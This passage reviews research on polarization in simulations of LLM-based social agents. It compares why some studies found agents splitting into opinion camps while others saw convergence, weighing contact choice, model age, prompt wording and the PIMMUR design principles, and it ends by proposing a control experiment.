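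The starting opinions in the studies by Piao and colleagues and Composta and colleagues are enough by themselves to favour opposite conclusions. But they don't fully explain why camps formed. When Piao and colleagues started a population with 80% of agents neutral and 10% leaning moderately to each side, it still divided, only more slowly.

The explanation with the most direct support is that agents split into two balanced camps because they could choose their contacts. The camps did not form when Piao and colleagues fixed or randomised the contacts. Results at a lower temperature of 0.5 also fit this explanation, since agents changed only 1.3% of their ties per round, less than half the usual rate, and their opinions were less extreme.

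But the freedom to choose contacts is not enough to produce a split. Bin Tareaf's agents could follow and unfollow freely, and their ties stayed unrelated to their opinions. At each step they took one action, which could be a post or reply instead of a change to their ties, whereas the agents of Piao and colleagues had to judge a contact in every round. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents choose whom to listen to, populations that started neutral still converged. Larooij and Törnberg's agents did build a strongly segregated follow network, but they had personas with party loyalties. The studies of Moltbook described earlier found communities among its agents, but no evidence that the communities hold different opinions.

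Model age may partly explain why the studies disagree. Piao and colleagues found that agents formed camps when they ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and ChatGLM, all now old. The studies that found no spontaneous split or no repulsion mostly used newer models. But age can't be the only cause, because Composta and colleagues also used old models and their agents drifted toward neutral. Chuang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents also converged, though on questions with a known answer.

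### The PIMMUR critique

Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers generally design such simulations. Under their PIMMUR principles (profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism), agents should differ from one another, interact and remember. Prompts should not steer them toward a result, agents should not recognise the experiment, and researchers should compare the outcome with real data. According to Bin Tareaf's summary of the critique, reported group effects can vanish or reverse when a study follows such principles.

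This objection applies to the prompts used by Piao and colleagues, who told agents that people "are divided into 5 standpoints" and instructed them to persuade one another. Before choosing an opinion, each agent read the question "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency". On party support, the neutral option was to "not have a tendency", so the wording nudged agents away from neutral. The wording can't have created two camps by itself, because agents discussing the flat Earth followed the same template and agreed. It may be that the wording moved agents out of the neutral position and their choice of contacts kept the two camps from converging.

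Bin Tareaf accepts the critique and uses a stricter design, with varied personas, limited agent memory, open-ended prompts that never mention an experiment, and one condition that uses human personality norms. Lasting camps still appeared among highly neurotic agents, but the researcher had assigned that personality, and in Qwen2.5-7B it sharply reduced variance. A study can therefore follow all six principles and still produce a result that depends on the model.

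The principles also don't require a control without messages, and Piao and colleagues did not run one. Their system would be a good one for settling the dispute, since it produced the clearest camps. Researchers could run it on current models, with and without messages from other agents, and ask a neutral question such as "What is your opinion now?" If two camps formed only when agents could read one another's messages and choose their contacts, that would be good evidence of spontaneous polarization. If moderate opinions also disappeared without messages, the wording or the model's own opinion would be the more likely cause.
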